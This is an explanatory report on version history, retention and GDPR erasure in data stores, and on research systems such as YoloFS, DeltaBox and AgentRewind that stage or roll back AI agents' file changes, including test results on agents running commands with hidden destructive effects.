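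Strunk and colleagues, who designed the self-securing storage device, used the formula to estimate how long 10 GB of space for old versions would last. It would hold more than 90 days of history at the HP server's rate, over 70 days at 143 MB a day, the average for servers in another study, and only 10 days at 1 GB a day. Storing just the differences between versions and compressing them would extend these periods about fivefold, to between 50 and 470 days. They based that factor on one week of their own program code, and data such as video would compress much less.

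They counted every write because their device has to keep everything. Otherwise, an intruder could hide tools in a folder whose versions weren't kept. An owner who only wants protection from accidents can exempt temporary files. If the HP researchers had versioned only the files that seemed worth versioning, 10 GB would have held about 19 years of changes, not counting metadata (the records of each file's name, size and location).

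Metadata can take up a large part of the storage that versioning uses. The Elephant file system normally used 168 bytes to describe a file but 4 kilobytes once the file had a history, about 24 times as much. Soules, Goodson and colleagues found that old metadata in conventional versioning systems can take as much space as the old data itself. They recorded each metadata change as a short journal entry, which reduced the space needed for the journaled metadata by 80%.

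### Databases that agents branch

Recent measurements mostly concern branches, which are writable copies of a database that share unchanged data with the original. An agent can try a change in a branch, and the owner can then merge or discard the result. In *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), creating a branch of a 100 GB table took 0.2 seconds and 314 kilobytes, while a full copy took 115 seconds and 34 GB. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the database. The 314 kilobytes is the space used before the agent changes anything. After that, the space grows with V, as in any other versioned store.

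Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *BranchBench*, measured storage use once agents start work. In a simulated programming project, Neon used 4.0 GB of extra storage, while Dolt, a database with Git-style versions, used 93 MB. The agents were adding columns and filling them with data, and Neon seems to share little between branches after such changes. The comparison is reliable only to an order of magnitude, because Neon finished 25 of the 100 steps and its storage statistics were updated only once an hour.

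In another workload, agents created branches to reproduce a fault and then deleted them. Dolt used 64 MB and Neon reported none, because Dolt had kept the history of the deleted branches and Neon had reclaimed the space. A low storage figure can mean the old data is gone, so an owner comparing products should check which versions each one still holds at the end of the test.

None of the systems that Ang and colleagues tested in April 2026 could complete all five workloads within two hours. By September, *Chronos* had done so, and Gou and colleagues had run a simulation with 1,000 agents in 400 seconds. Both results come from the systems' own developers.

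### Slower operation and more complicated clean-up

Versioning can slow down everyday work. Adding Chronos to the PostgreSQL database reduced the number of operations per second by 15% to 43%, and the reduction was smaller when programs mostly read data. Analytical queries in a second database took 12% longer on average. But Chronos keeps only one current version of a record per branch, so if an agent changes a record ten times in its branch, only the last value remains. A store that keeps every change might be slower because it would have more versions to search.

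Ang and colleagues found that reads in Dolt could be 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. The shop is unlikely to see slowdowns like these, because the worst results came from a workload with 1,000 branches in use at once. When only one branch was active, the number of other branches did not affect read speed. Neon read quickly but took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch.

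Elephant made deletion faster by leaving a background cleaner to free the space later. In Strunk and colleagues' device, continuous cleaning cut performance by about half in the worst case, though much of the slowdown came from the device's data layout on disk. With live data filling 60% of the disk and history another 20%, they estimated that the history accounted for about 10 percentage points of the slowdown. Running the cleaner when the disk is idle would hide most of this.

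Old versions also limit compaction, a database's routine clean-up of outdated records. The database that Gou and colleagues used can't compact or remove any file that a named snapshot still needs. An agent that takes a snapshot before every task and never deletes one will steadily increase the storage bill and make compaction less effective. Gou and colleagues list retention among their unsolved problems.

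Finding a mistake among many versions also takes time. In a test with 1,000 changed rows in a 100 GB table, an ordinary query took over five minutes to compare the old and new tables. The system's built-in comparison took 0.19 seconds because it read only the changed parts. A check that fast could run after every agent task, so mistakes would be found sooner.

Versioning can also weaken a database's safeguards. Chronos can't use PostgreSQL's built-in rules to reject errors such as an order for a customer who doesn't exist, so the application has to check for them.

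### When a program picks up an outdated version

Old versions can cause errors if a program uses one as the current version. AI systems that search a collection by meaning are particularly at risk, because an old version of a document usually matches a question as well as the new one does.

*VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) tested a language model on 100 questions about software manuals and release notes that existed in several versions. One question was how stable a certain function was in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. Ordinary search misled the model by returning passages from three versions, including a later one in which the function was marked for removal. Overall, the model answered 58% of the questions correctly with ordinary search and 90% with a search that tracked versions. A much smaller model improved only from 47% to 55%.

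Outdated results can make a language model's answers less accurate even when the top result is current. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 facts that change over time, such as which team a player belongs to, to compare a memory that kept every statement with one that followed a retention policy. Both returned the same statement first for every question, but when the statements had no dates, the accuracy of the answers differed by 29.5 percentage points with one language model and 65.6 with another. The likely reason is that the models also read the outdated statements lower in the results.

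Purging old versions early would reduce this confusion, but the owner could no longer restore them. *MoM* (2026) proposes marking them as superseded instead. If a runner's best time for 5 kilometres improves from 27:12 to 25:50, an ordinary question returns 25:50, but the older time is still available on request and can be made current again if the update was wrong. In the tests reported in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), marking superseded facts reduced answers based on outdated values to about zero. S3 already returns the current version by default when an object is requested by name, and a search index built over a versioned store needs the same default.

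### Keeping everything, thinning and landmarks

Keeping every version forever means a deletion can be undone no matter how late it is noticed, but the storage cost keeps growing. With 1 TB of live data and 2% daily change, the store would need 8.3 TB after a year and 37.5 TB after five. The Elephant file system let users choose among four retention policies for each file or folder.

| Policy | Versions kept | Suited to |
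|---|---|---|
| Keep One | Only the current one | Temporary files and files that a program can regenerate |
| Keep Safe | Every version, until a set period after its replacement or deletion | Files that need only an undo period |
| Keep Landmarks | The same, plus selected older versions | Documents and program code that people edit |
| Keep All | Every version, without a time limit | The few files that need a full history |

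Thinning means removing some old versions and keeping others, for instance one a day after the first week and one a month after that. It saves the most space on files that change often. If a clerk edits a price list every day for a month, thinning to one version a month removes nearly all the old versions. It saves nothing on a photograph that nobody edited before an agent deleted it, since only one old version exists. Thinning is therefore fairly safe for long-lived files that an agent deletes, but riskier for files that the agent damages by editing.

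Landmark policies are meant to keep the versions that matter. In Elephant, users could mark versions as landmarks, and the system marked others in case users forgot. Santry and colleagues had noticed that people tend to edit a file in short bursts separated by long quiet periods, so they suggested keeping the newest version from each burst. For example, the system might treat month-old versions saved within a minute of each other as one burst.

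This rule can keep the wrong version when an agent is changing files. Suppose the owner saves the price list at 10:00:10 and an agent blanks it at 10:00:40. A month later, the rule would keep the blank file and discard the good one. Santry and colleagues mention another rule that would handle this case better by keeping any version that differs greatly from the next one. Blanking a file is a large change, so this second rule would keep the version before it, but it would not protect the good version if the agent got only one price wrong.

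Thinning can also leave related files with versions from different times. If the shop keeps its customer records in one file and its orders in another, it can restore both to the same moment only if it still has versions of both from that moment. Elephant recorded where it had removed versions, so users could see the gaps, and it could treat related files as a group when deciding what to keep.

Strunk and colleagues advised against any thinning of versions within the detection window, because an intruder could exploit almost any thinning rule to get rid of the good ones. It is safer to keep every version until the window ends and thin only older ones, as Keep Landmarks does. Strunk and colleagues suggested adding long-term landmarks to their own device for the same reason.

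It is still uncertain how well landmark rules select which versions to keep. Santry and colleagues ran two trials, one with eight graduate students for about four weeks and one with a class of twenty for about two weeks. The students went back to old versions, but the trials kept every version and were too short to test the effects of removing some. The researchers thought it would take many months of use to learn whether people later wanted versions that a landmark policy had removed.

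## What if the data has to be deleted?

Sometimes an owner has to remove old versions before the retention window ends. The clerk was right to delete customer 4118 on Friday, but the phone number is still in the shop's log. If the customer asks the shop to erase it, the shop will have difficulty because the log keeps deleted records, which is also what let the shop restore 4117 and 4119. A similar problem arises when someone saves a password in a project by mistake, or when the stored data includes something the owner may not lawfully keep.

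### What the right to erasure requires

In the European Union, Article 17 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, gives people the right to have an organisation erase data about them "without undue delay". The right applies on any of six grounds, including that the organisation no longer needs the data, that it processed the data unlawfully, or that the person has withdrawn consent and nothing else justifies keeping the data. A separate principle, storage limitation, requires organisations to stop keeping personal data they no longer need, even if nobody asks them to.

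An exception to the right lets an organisation keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation, to defend a legal claim or for archiving in the public interest. *Saxony-Anhalt regulator says recycle bin does not count as GDPR deletion* (Rijo, 2026) describes a guide from that German state's regulator, which gives small firms a model schedule for keeping invoices for 10 years and job applicants' files for 6 months. The shop may therefore have to erase customer 4118's phone number but keep an invoice to the same customer, which it can't do if it can only purge whole backups or whole logs.

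A delete marker is not enough when data has to be deleted, because it hides the data but leaves it readable. The Saxony-Anhalt guide doesn't accept moving a file to the recycle bin as deletion. Rijo (2026) reports a similar view of paper records in *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase*. In a case about a man's entry in a baptism register, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice said that crossing out an entry does not erase it if people can still read it. The adviser's opinion does not bind the court.

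The Catholic Herald's *EU bishops defend baptismal records against GDPR right to erasure* reports the Catholic bishops' argument that baptismal entries document events of theological, historical and legal significance. Someone could also defend an append-only log as a record of what happened, but that argument seems much weaker for a shop's list of phone numbers than for a historical register.

### Backups and fixed purge windows

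Erasing the live record leaves copies in the backups. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The European Data Protection Board published the results in its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for applying erasure requests to backups and waited for old ones to expire. Each authority chose which organisations to contact, so the findings are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often.

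The EDPB accepts that changing a backup is not always advisable, because the owner may need it intact after an attack. In that case, it expects the organisation to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. Suppose the shop erases customer 4118's record and a week later has to restore a backup from before the erasure. The record returns, and the shop uses its list of erasures to delete it again. The list should contain record numbers and no names, so that it doesn't keep personal data the shop was asked to erase. The shop also has to store the list outside the backup, because the restore would otherwise replace it with an older version that lacks the latest requests.

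The simplest technical answer is to purge every old version after a fixed period. Suppose the store purges a deleted record's contents after W days and each backup expires after B days. If the backups contain only current data, the last copy disappears after W or B days, whichever is longer. If they also contain old versions, a backup made just before the purge still includes the record, so the last copy survives for W + B days. If both periods are 30 days, the last copy disappears after 30 days in the first case and 60 in the second.

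It is unclear whether 60 days counts as "without undue delay". The EDPB says it may issue guidance on what that phrase means for backups. It describes one organisation's process as "interesting". When the retention period ends, the organisation moves a person's data to a separate system that employees cannot access, then permanently erases the data a month later. This resembles soft deletion, but the EDPB also calls the separate system anonymised, so the example gives only limited support for keeping readable records for another month.

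A retention lock that nobody can lift early also blocks required deletions, so a lock on personal data should last no longer than the owner could justify delaying a deletion.

Some data has to be deleted before its retention window ends. For example, Hungary's data protection authority ordered an organisation to erase without delay a video of its members in an altercation with another person. For orders like this, and for images that are illegal to possess, the owner needs a way to purge particular versions early. One person can list the exact version IDs, and a second can check them and then run the purge with a credential that no agent has. The owner may need to ask the police or a lawyer before purging, since the content could be evidence.

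### Keeping personal data outside the log

A fixed window doesn't suit a log that the owner wants to keep for many years. The hardest case is a blockchain, a hash-chained ledger that many parties copy. Removing an entry breaks the chain, and even if most parties agree to the change, some may keep their old copies. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) nevertheless rule out technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. If the designers provided no way to erase data, the owner may have to delete the whole blockchain.

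Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected that the draft guidelines showed "a disconnect from the operational realities of blockchain systems". Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports that the final version changed little. The objection has some force for public blockchains that already contain personal data, because nobody controls all the copies, but it is weaker for an owner who is still choosing where to store data. The EDPB advises looking at other tools if a blockchain's strong integrity isn't necessary.

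The shop can keep personal data outside its permanent log and put only a reference in the log. The EDPB prefers this arrangement for blockchains, but the shop can use it even though its log is not one.

| | Permanent log | Customer table |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | "4118 created, details in entry X7" | X7: name, number ending in 61 |
| After erasure | The same entry, then "X7 erased" | No entry X7 |

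The log still records when the shop created and erased the customer's record, but it no longer contains a way to find the customer's name or phone number. It also can't restore them after a mistaken deletion. The customer table therefore needs to keep its own old versions for a set retention window.

An owner may want the log to prove that nobody has altered the details. The shop could put a hash of the phone number in the log, but a plain hash gives the number away. There are only 10¹⁰ ten-digit numbers, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try them all in ten seconds. Adding a long random value, called a salt, prevents this:

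h = H(s, d)

Here d is the customer's data, s is the salt and h is the hash that goes in the log. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many to try. The shop keeps d and s outside the log and deletes both when it erases the customer. The log's hash chain remains valid because h hasn't changed. A cryptographic commitment works similarly. With the strongest type, the EDPB considers it impossible to recover or even recognise the original data from what remains.

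The guidelines are somewhat inconsistent about hashes. In one passage they recommend hashes made with a secret key as proof that data existed, but in another they advise against recording hashed personal data on a blockchain at all. Using a random reference such as X7 instead of a hash avoids the problem.

The data left in the log can still identify someone. If it shows that customer 4118 ordered a wedding cake for delivery to a small village on a certain Saturday, a neighbour could work out who that was. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat data as anonymous only if they don't relate to an identified or identifiable person, and this may depend on who holds the data. The shop should therefore move delivery details out of the log too. Some organisations in the 2025 review had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, and the EDPB did not accept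 this as deletion.

### Encrypting each person's data with its own key

By the time a customer asks for erasure, the data may be in dozens of backups, some on tapes in another building. Encryption lets the owner make all these copies unreadable by destroying one key. When the shop creates record 4118, it generates a random key for that customer, encrypts the details with it and writes only the encrypted version to the log. It keeps the key in a separate key store. A program that needs the phone number fetches the key and decrypts the record. To erase the customer's data, the shop destroys the key and leaves the log unchanged. This works even on versions under a retention lock.

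The EDPB advises against putting even encrypted personal data on a blockchain. It notes that encrypted personal data are still personal data under the GDPR, that destroying a key achieves nothing if someone has already copied it, and that any encryption method may eventually be broken if the data are kept indefinitely. An owner who can purge old versions is in a better position, because destroying the key takes effect quickly and the scheduled purge later removes the encrypted data as well. Neither step affects copies that a program has already decrypted, such as those in a search index or an agent's working files.

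This method also shifts the danger of a wrong deletion from the records to the keys. If the clean-up program had deleted customer 4117's key instead of the record, every version would survive in the log, in the backups and with a second provider, but nobody could read any of them. A million 256-bit keys take up only 32 megabytes, so one bad command could delete them all in seconds and make a whole customer database unreadable.

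The key store therefore needs its own delay and its own backups. The backups have to expire, though, because restoring an old key would restore access to the erased data. The table shows one possible schedule, with invented periods of 14 days for the delay and 7 days for each backup.

| Day | What happens | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A program disables the key, and reads of the record fail | Yes, by enabling the key again |
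| 1–13 | The owner reviews a list of disabled keys | Yes, in the same way |
| 14 | The key store destroys the key | Only from a backup of the key store |
| 21 | The last backup containing the key expires | No |

Ordinary programs and agents can have permission to create, use and disable keys. Only the key store's scheduled process should be able to destroy them, and no account that an agent can use should be able to shorten the delay or delete the backups. An agent could still make every record unreadable by disabling all the keys, but the owner would notice quickly and could re-enable them.

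### Leaked keys and personal data in git

Suppose a programmer commits and pushes a file containing the password to the shop's payment service, then notices the mistake an hour later. By then, an automatic test server and a colleague have both copied the repository. Deleting the file in a new commit leaves the password in the old one. Rewriting the history removes it from the server's branch, if the server permits the change, but the test server and the colleague still have the original commits, and Git has no command that recalls them. The colleague may even put the password back on the server by merging the old branch into the new one and pushing the result.

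If the repository was public, a stranger may have a copy too. The owner therefore has to assume the password is known and replace it by creating a new one, giving it to the programs that need it and cancelling the old one. The owner also has to check the payment service's records for any use by strangers since 10:01. If a stranger could do serious damage in the meantime, it is better to cancel the old password first, even though this briefly interrupts those programs. Once the old password no longer works anywhere, leaving it in the history does little harm, so the owner can keep the branch append-only.

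Replacing a leaked secret doesn't always help. If someone has already copied files encrypted with a leaked key, a new key won't protect those copies. A customer can't replace a date of birth either. When personal data get into git, the owner usually has to rewrite the history and ask everyone with a copy to delete it. Article 17 similarly requires an organisation that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data about the erasure request. Rewriting the history is itself a risky deletion, so a person should do it and check the result, using an administrator's credential that the agent doesn't have.

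### How Netflix makes deletion gradual and reversible

Large companies have to delete data from many stores at once. Arvind and Liu, in *Architecting a Centralized Platform for Data Deletion at Netflix*, describe a system that deletes the data of former customers and test accounts. A record in Netflix's main database, Cassandra, may also have copies in a search index, a fast temporary store and S3, and these would remain if only the original were deleted.

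The teams that own the data first register each dataset and the field that identifies the customer. A scheduled job then looks for records that should be gone, searching backups to avoid slowing down the live databases. Because the backups may be a few hours old, a second job checks whether anyone has since restored or re-entered a record, and leaves any such record off the final list.

The deletion service works through the list slowly. It starts at a low rate, speeds up as engineers gain confidence and slows down when a database is busy. Arvind and Liu give performance as the reason, since Cassandra has to read past large numbers of delete markers after a bulk deletion. A slow rate also limits the damage from a wrong list. If the shop's list wrongly included 100,000 customers and the service deleted 1,000 an hour, someone who noticed after six hours could still save 94,000.

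The service also sends the full contents of each deleted record to a journal that Netflix keeps in cheap storage for 30 days. Arvind said problems usually show up within a week, and the longer period leaves extra time. If a customer reports missing data, engineers can look up the deletion in the journal, find other deletions from the same time and restore the records.

When writes conflict, Cassandra keeps the one with the latest timestamp. A record restored with the current time would therefore replace anything a customer had entered since the deletion. Netflix instead gives it a timestamp one millisecond after the original, so any newer entry takes precedence. If the clean-up program deleted customer 4117 at 15:00 and a clerk re-entered the customer at 15:40, this method would keep the clerk's version, even if the clerk had typed the wrong number. The old number would still be in the journal.

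Deleted data can also come back by accident. Cassandra keeps a delete marker for a set time so that every machine with a copy can receive it. At Netflix, a configuration mistake left part of a database down for more than 24 hours, longer than the markers were kept. When the affected machine came back, the data it should have deleted reappeared. Netflix therefore repeats its search regularly and puts any record that survived or reappeared back on the list.

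Netflix's engineers had identified 1,300 datasets for the system and checked 125 of them. They reported 76.8 billion rows of deletable data. These figures come from the platform's builders and show the size of the backlog more clearly than the reliability of the deletions. The journal also keeps erased data for up to another month. That is reasonable for test accounts, but for a customer's erasure request Netflix would have to justify the delay and restrict who can read the journal.

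### Retained data as a liability

Some privacy specialists and engineers regard stored data as a liability, because an organisation can't leak data it no longer has. Versioning adds to the risk by preserving details that the owner thinks are gone, and an agent that can read old versions can leak them. Arvind and Liu list storage bills and lost customer trust among the consequences of not deleting data.

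Regulators can also fine organisations that ignore people's rights under the GDPR. The maximum is €20 million or, for a company, 4% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The fines that the EDPB describes are much smaller. Finland's authority fined a private parking company €75,000, partly for failing to delete data it no longer needed, and a court reduced the fine to €70,000. The Dutch authority fined another organisation €6,000 for ignoring removal requests and having no method for handling them. In Malta, a vehicle insurer had to erase the data of someone who had asked for a quotation but never bought a policy.

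These cases concern organisations that kept data without a good reason or ignored requests. They are weak evidence against keeping deleted records for a few weeks in case the deletion was a mistake. Losing data can also harm the people it describes, for example if a clinic's agent deletes a patient's allergy record. The EDPB calls backups an important tool for protecting personal data.

The liability argument is more convincing against long windows. With the invented delays used earlier, extending a window from 30 days to 60 catches only about one more wrong deletion in 100, but keeps every correctly deleted customer's details in storage for twice as long. The argument has little force for data that isn't about people. The shop could reasonably purge customers' details after 30 days and keep every version of its price list for years.

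## Does the ability to undo help AI agents, and what stays lost?

Old versions of a price list help the shop only after someone notices that an agent has spoiled the current one. An agent that could see and reverse what its last command changed might repair the damage before the owner noticed. Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that give agents this ability. It helped agents a good deal in tests, but they still can't reverse anything that has already reached another person or company.

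### How YoloFS holds back an agent's changes

After studying 290 reports of agents misusing files, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that sits between an agent and the computer's ordinary files. The agent can read those files, but its changes are staged, meaning they are kept in a separate area until the user commits them. If the agent deletes the shop's returns policy, the file disappears from the agent's view of the folder but stays on the disk. At the end of the session, the user reviews a list of changes and either commits them or aborts the session. The agent can do neither, and it can't get around YoloFS, because YoloFS is the only filesystem its commands can access. YoloFS therefore also protects ignored files and files outside the project, which Git misses.

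YoloFS records the changes in a journal, an append-only file. This table shows a short session in which a tidying script deletes the returns policy by mistake.

| Step | Entry added to the journal | prices.txt | returns.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First command changes a price | "prices.txt is now staged file 1", then "snapshot A" | Staged file 1 | Original |
| Second command runs the script | "returns.txt deleted", then "snapshot B" | Staged file 1 | – |
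| Agent goes back | "returned to A" | Staged file 1 | Original |
| Third command changes another price | "prices.txt is now staged file 2", then "snapshot C" | Staged file 2 | Original |

By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. The snapshot is only a marker in the journal, so it takes almost no time or space. When the agent next writes to a file staged before the latest marker, YoloFS first makes a new copy, so the third command produced staged file 2 and left file 1 unchanged.

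To return to snapshot A, the software replays the journal entries that led to A, skipping any that an earlier return had abandoned. This rebuilds the list of which contents belong to which name. The later entries stay in the journal, so the agent can return to B if going back was a mistake, and the user can see during the review that the script deleted a file. Zhong and colleagues point out that rolling back in two older filesystems, ZFS and WAFL, discards everything after the restored snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong.

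YoloFS saves the state only between commands, so if one command writes to a file several times, only the last result survives. A larger gap, which NaSh's overlays share, is that nobody can undo a change after the user commits it, which may be only a few minutes after the agent finishes. An owner who uses staging still needs a versioned store for the committed files.

### Tests on 11 destructive commands and 112 routine tasks

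Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. For example, a program for checking code style deleted source files, and a packaging command deleted the code it had just packaged. In some tasks the agent could have read the damaging script beforehand, while in others the damaging instructions were behind several layers of scripts or inside a compiled program. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran the tasks with and without YoloFS, and three other agents ran them without it.

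| Agent | Undid the damage | Left the damage staged for the user | Asked the user first | Did the damage | Failed to run the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Codex asked each time because its sandbox had blocked the command. The question showed the command but not its hidden effects, so Zhong and colleagues didn't count asking as preventing harm.

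With YoloFS, the original files survived in all 11 tasks because nothing reaches them before a commit. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks, although nobody had told it to look for any. In one, it saw that the style checker had deleted two files, judged this unusual for such a tool, and undid the deletion. In the other three tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the originals, which the agent took for normal deployment. A user would have had to catch that when reviewing the changes, and the experiment didn't test whether users do.

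The projects contained 10 to 41 lines of code. Zhong and colleagues kept them small so that every agent had a fair chance of inspecting them, but two deleted files stand out more in a tiny project than among the hundreds of files that a real build may change. Eleven tasks are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of such commands, 8 out of 11 would be compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 94%. Newer models may do better.

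The other 112 tasks were harmless single operations, such as copying, listing or deleting one file. Claude Code completed 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of questions to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. With YoloFS, it asked nothing about files inside the project, where the user could undo any change. Codex completed every task and also averaged 0.4 questions, but it does so by letting the agent write freely inside the project. The tasks were too short to show whether staging gets in the way during a long job.

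YoloFS read and wrote a staged 1-gigabyte file at within 2% of the speed of ext4, the standard Linux filesystem underneath it. In a longer test, the researchers built the Linux kernel and made a series of changes to it. YoloFS took as long as ext4, plus 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end. The overhead is higher for large files because YoloFS copies the whole file when an agent first opens it for writing. Changing the title of a 20-gigabyte video would take another 20 gigabytes of storage until the user commits or aborts the change.

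### Taking a snapshot only before risky commands

YoloFS keeps every change because its snapshots use few resources. When a snapshot requires copying a whole folder, designers may choose to take one only when a command looks dangerous. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes such a system, which sorts commands into three classes by their text. "Safe" commands run without a snapshot, "unsafe" commands never run, and "uncertain" commands run after the system copies the project folder.

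What happens to the copy depends on the command's exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. Zero means that the program met no error. In outline, the published algorithm for an uncertain command is:

1. Copy the folder.
2. Run the command.
3. If the exit code is not zero, restore the folder from the copy.
4. If the exit code is zero, discard the copy.

Suppose the agent runs a script that should delete an old draft but names the returns policy by mistake. The script deletes the policy and returns an exit code of zero, so the system treats the command as a success and discards the only remaining copy.

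| Command | Class | Exit code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the status of the repository | Safe | 0 | Runs without a snapshot |
| Erase the whole disk | Unsafe | None | Never runs |
| Install a package, with an error halfway | Uncertain | 1 | The system restores the folder |
| Run the script that deletes the wrong file | Uncertain | 0 | The deletion is permanent |

The system therefore protects against commands that fail with an error, but many wrong deletions run without one, as the deletion of record 4117 and Google Music's pipeline did. The rule can also discard useful work. Test programs usually return a non-zero exit code when a test fails, so the system would restore the folder and remove the test report that the agent needed.

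Yan reports a 100% success rate in each of four groups of 20 attempts: harmless commands, blocked commands, commands that failed, and valid changes. Yan did not test a group of commands that ran correctly but did the wrong thing, so the tests could not have revealed that problem. Yan reports 14.5% extra time, but in the paper's measurements a package installation took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69, which is 39% longer.

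The simplest fix is to keep the copies for a set period whatever the exit code, but with this design that would use a lot of storage. Yan's test folder held 250 megabytes, so 200 uncertain commands would produce 50 gigabytes of copies, most of them nearly identical. A store that shares unchanged blocks between copies avoids this duplication.

Even if the copies were kept, the system would still need to identify risky commands. It identifies them by their text, so it has the same weakness as the filters in coding agents. It is better to check what the command did. DeltaBox, a system for agents that explore many possible solutions, can skip most of the work of a snapshot when a command appears only to read files. But it still preserves the files if anything has changed, so misclassifying a command loses no data.

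### Going back to try again

In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) aimed to make returning to an earlier state fast enough to do constantly. An agent repairing a program may try one fix, test it, return to an earlier point and try another, dozens of times. Restoring the files alone isn't enough, because programs also keep data in memory. If the shop restores last week's price list while a pricing program is running, the program still has the newer prices in memory and may write them back over the restored ones.

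DeltaBox saves the files and the running program together. It saves the files by freezing the layer that holds recent changes and putting an empty layer on top, much like an overlay in NaSh. It saves the program by making a frozen copy that shares all unchanged memory with the original. Both steps are quick because little changes from one action to the next. In the recorded runs the researchers studied, an average step changed 12.2% of the program's memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

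DeltaBox saved a state in 10.83 milliseconds, while the agent was waiting for the language model to reply, and restored one in 1.86 milliseconds on average. Two existing systems that save whole virtual machines took 425 and 644 milliseconds to restore a state. Saving and restoring used over 40% of the running time with those systems and 1–2% with DeltaBox. The tests replayed recorded runs, so they measured speed but not whether DeltaBox helps agents solve more problems.

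DeltaBox is also a poor substitute for an owner's version history. It covers only the folder the agent is working on, and a clean-up program removes saved states that the search can no longer return to, even though the owner might still want one of them.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether going back helps agents. The system it describes saves the project's files and the agent's conversation each time the language model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point, and the system restores the files and conversation from that point and adds the agent's summary of what it tried and why it failed.

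The researchers tested this on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the agent completed 62.2% of the assignments when it could only continue from where it was and 87.8% when it could go back. They also continued 50 failed runs both ways. The agent rescued 30% of them with AgentRewind and 8% without it.

| What the agent could do | Assignments completed |
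|---|---|
| Restore files and conversation, with notes | 87.8% |
| Restore files only, with notes | 65.9% |
| Carry on without going back | 62.2% |
| Restore files and conversation, without notes | 51.2% |
| Restore the conversation only, with notes | 43.9% |

The last row is the most relevant to data loss. Agents that restored their conversation but not their files did much worse than agents that never went back. The restored conversation described the folder as it was before the abandoned attempt, but the files still had the damage from that attempt.

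In one assignment, an agent had to repair software that reads FITS files, a format for astronomical images, without changing six deliberately broken test files. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. The agent that could only continue from that point made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals, which were gone. Another agent started over after each failure. This restored the originals every time but discarded its finished repairs, and it failed all 26 times. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before the overwrite, kept the repairs, changed the setting and completed the assignment.

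The choice of assignments probably explains part of the gain. Zhuang and colleagues wrote the assignments themselves and included many operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test set made by other researchers, the improvement was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. In the assignments by Zhuang and colleagues, a checking program also showed the agent after each attempt which requirement it had failed to meet. Most people who give work to an agent have no such program. An agent that doesn't know it has deleted the wrong file has no reason to undo the deletion, so the owner needs a copy that lasts until someone notices the mistake.

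### Undoing what an agent has remembered

Some agents keep notes about their users and past work and rely on them for months, so a wrong note can do harm long after the conversation that produced it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory. It finds much more research on collecting and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". It describes its collection as a map of the field, not a complete count.

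*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) is one of the exceptions. It adds each change in an agent's memory to an append-only log and saves the whole memory as a new version every time. A pointer marks the version in use. To undo a change, the system moves the pointer to an earlier version. The agent can then read only what was in memory at that time, but the later versions remain in the store.

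Users can ask an agent in ordinary words to restore an earlier version of its memory, without knowing the version's number. For example, if the agent has wrongly noted that a customer moved to New York, the user can ask it to go back to before the move. ChronoMem searches short descriptions of the changes, ranks the matches and restores the best one. Su and colleagues report that agents then answered questions much more consistently with the restored memory than when a prompt told them to ignore what came later. The search can pick the wrong version, so it is safer to have the system show the chosen version before restoring it and keep the later ones.

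Restoring the whole memory also hides every correct note made since the mistake. If the agent recorded the wrong address on Monday and ten correct facts by Friday, going back to Sunday removes all eleven from view. Saving the whole memory each time uses a lot of space as well. If every write adds one note of the same size, then after n writes the store holds

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

notes. A thousand writes would produce about half a million stored notes, of which only a thousand are different. The notes are short, so this may be affordable.

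Restoring a memory doesn't reverse what the agent did because of the faulty version. If a shop's agent wrongly noted that all customers get a 40% discount and emailed the offer to 500 of them, those customers will still have the email after the note is corrected.

### Secrets, messages and payments

A version history can restore the contents of a store, but it can't make someone forget a password they have seen or recall a sent email before anyone reads it. None of the systems above is claimed to do either. DeltaBox keeps an agent's network connections working when the agent returns to an earlier state, but it doesn't undo anything at the other end of those connections. AgentRewind restores only the project's files and the agent's conversation.

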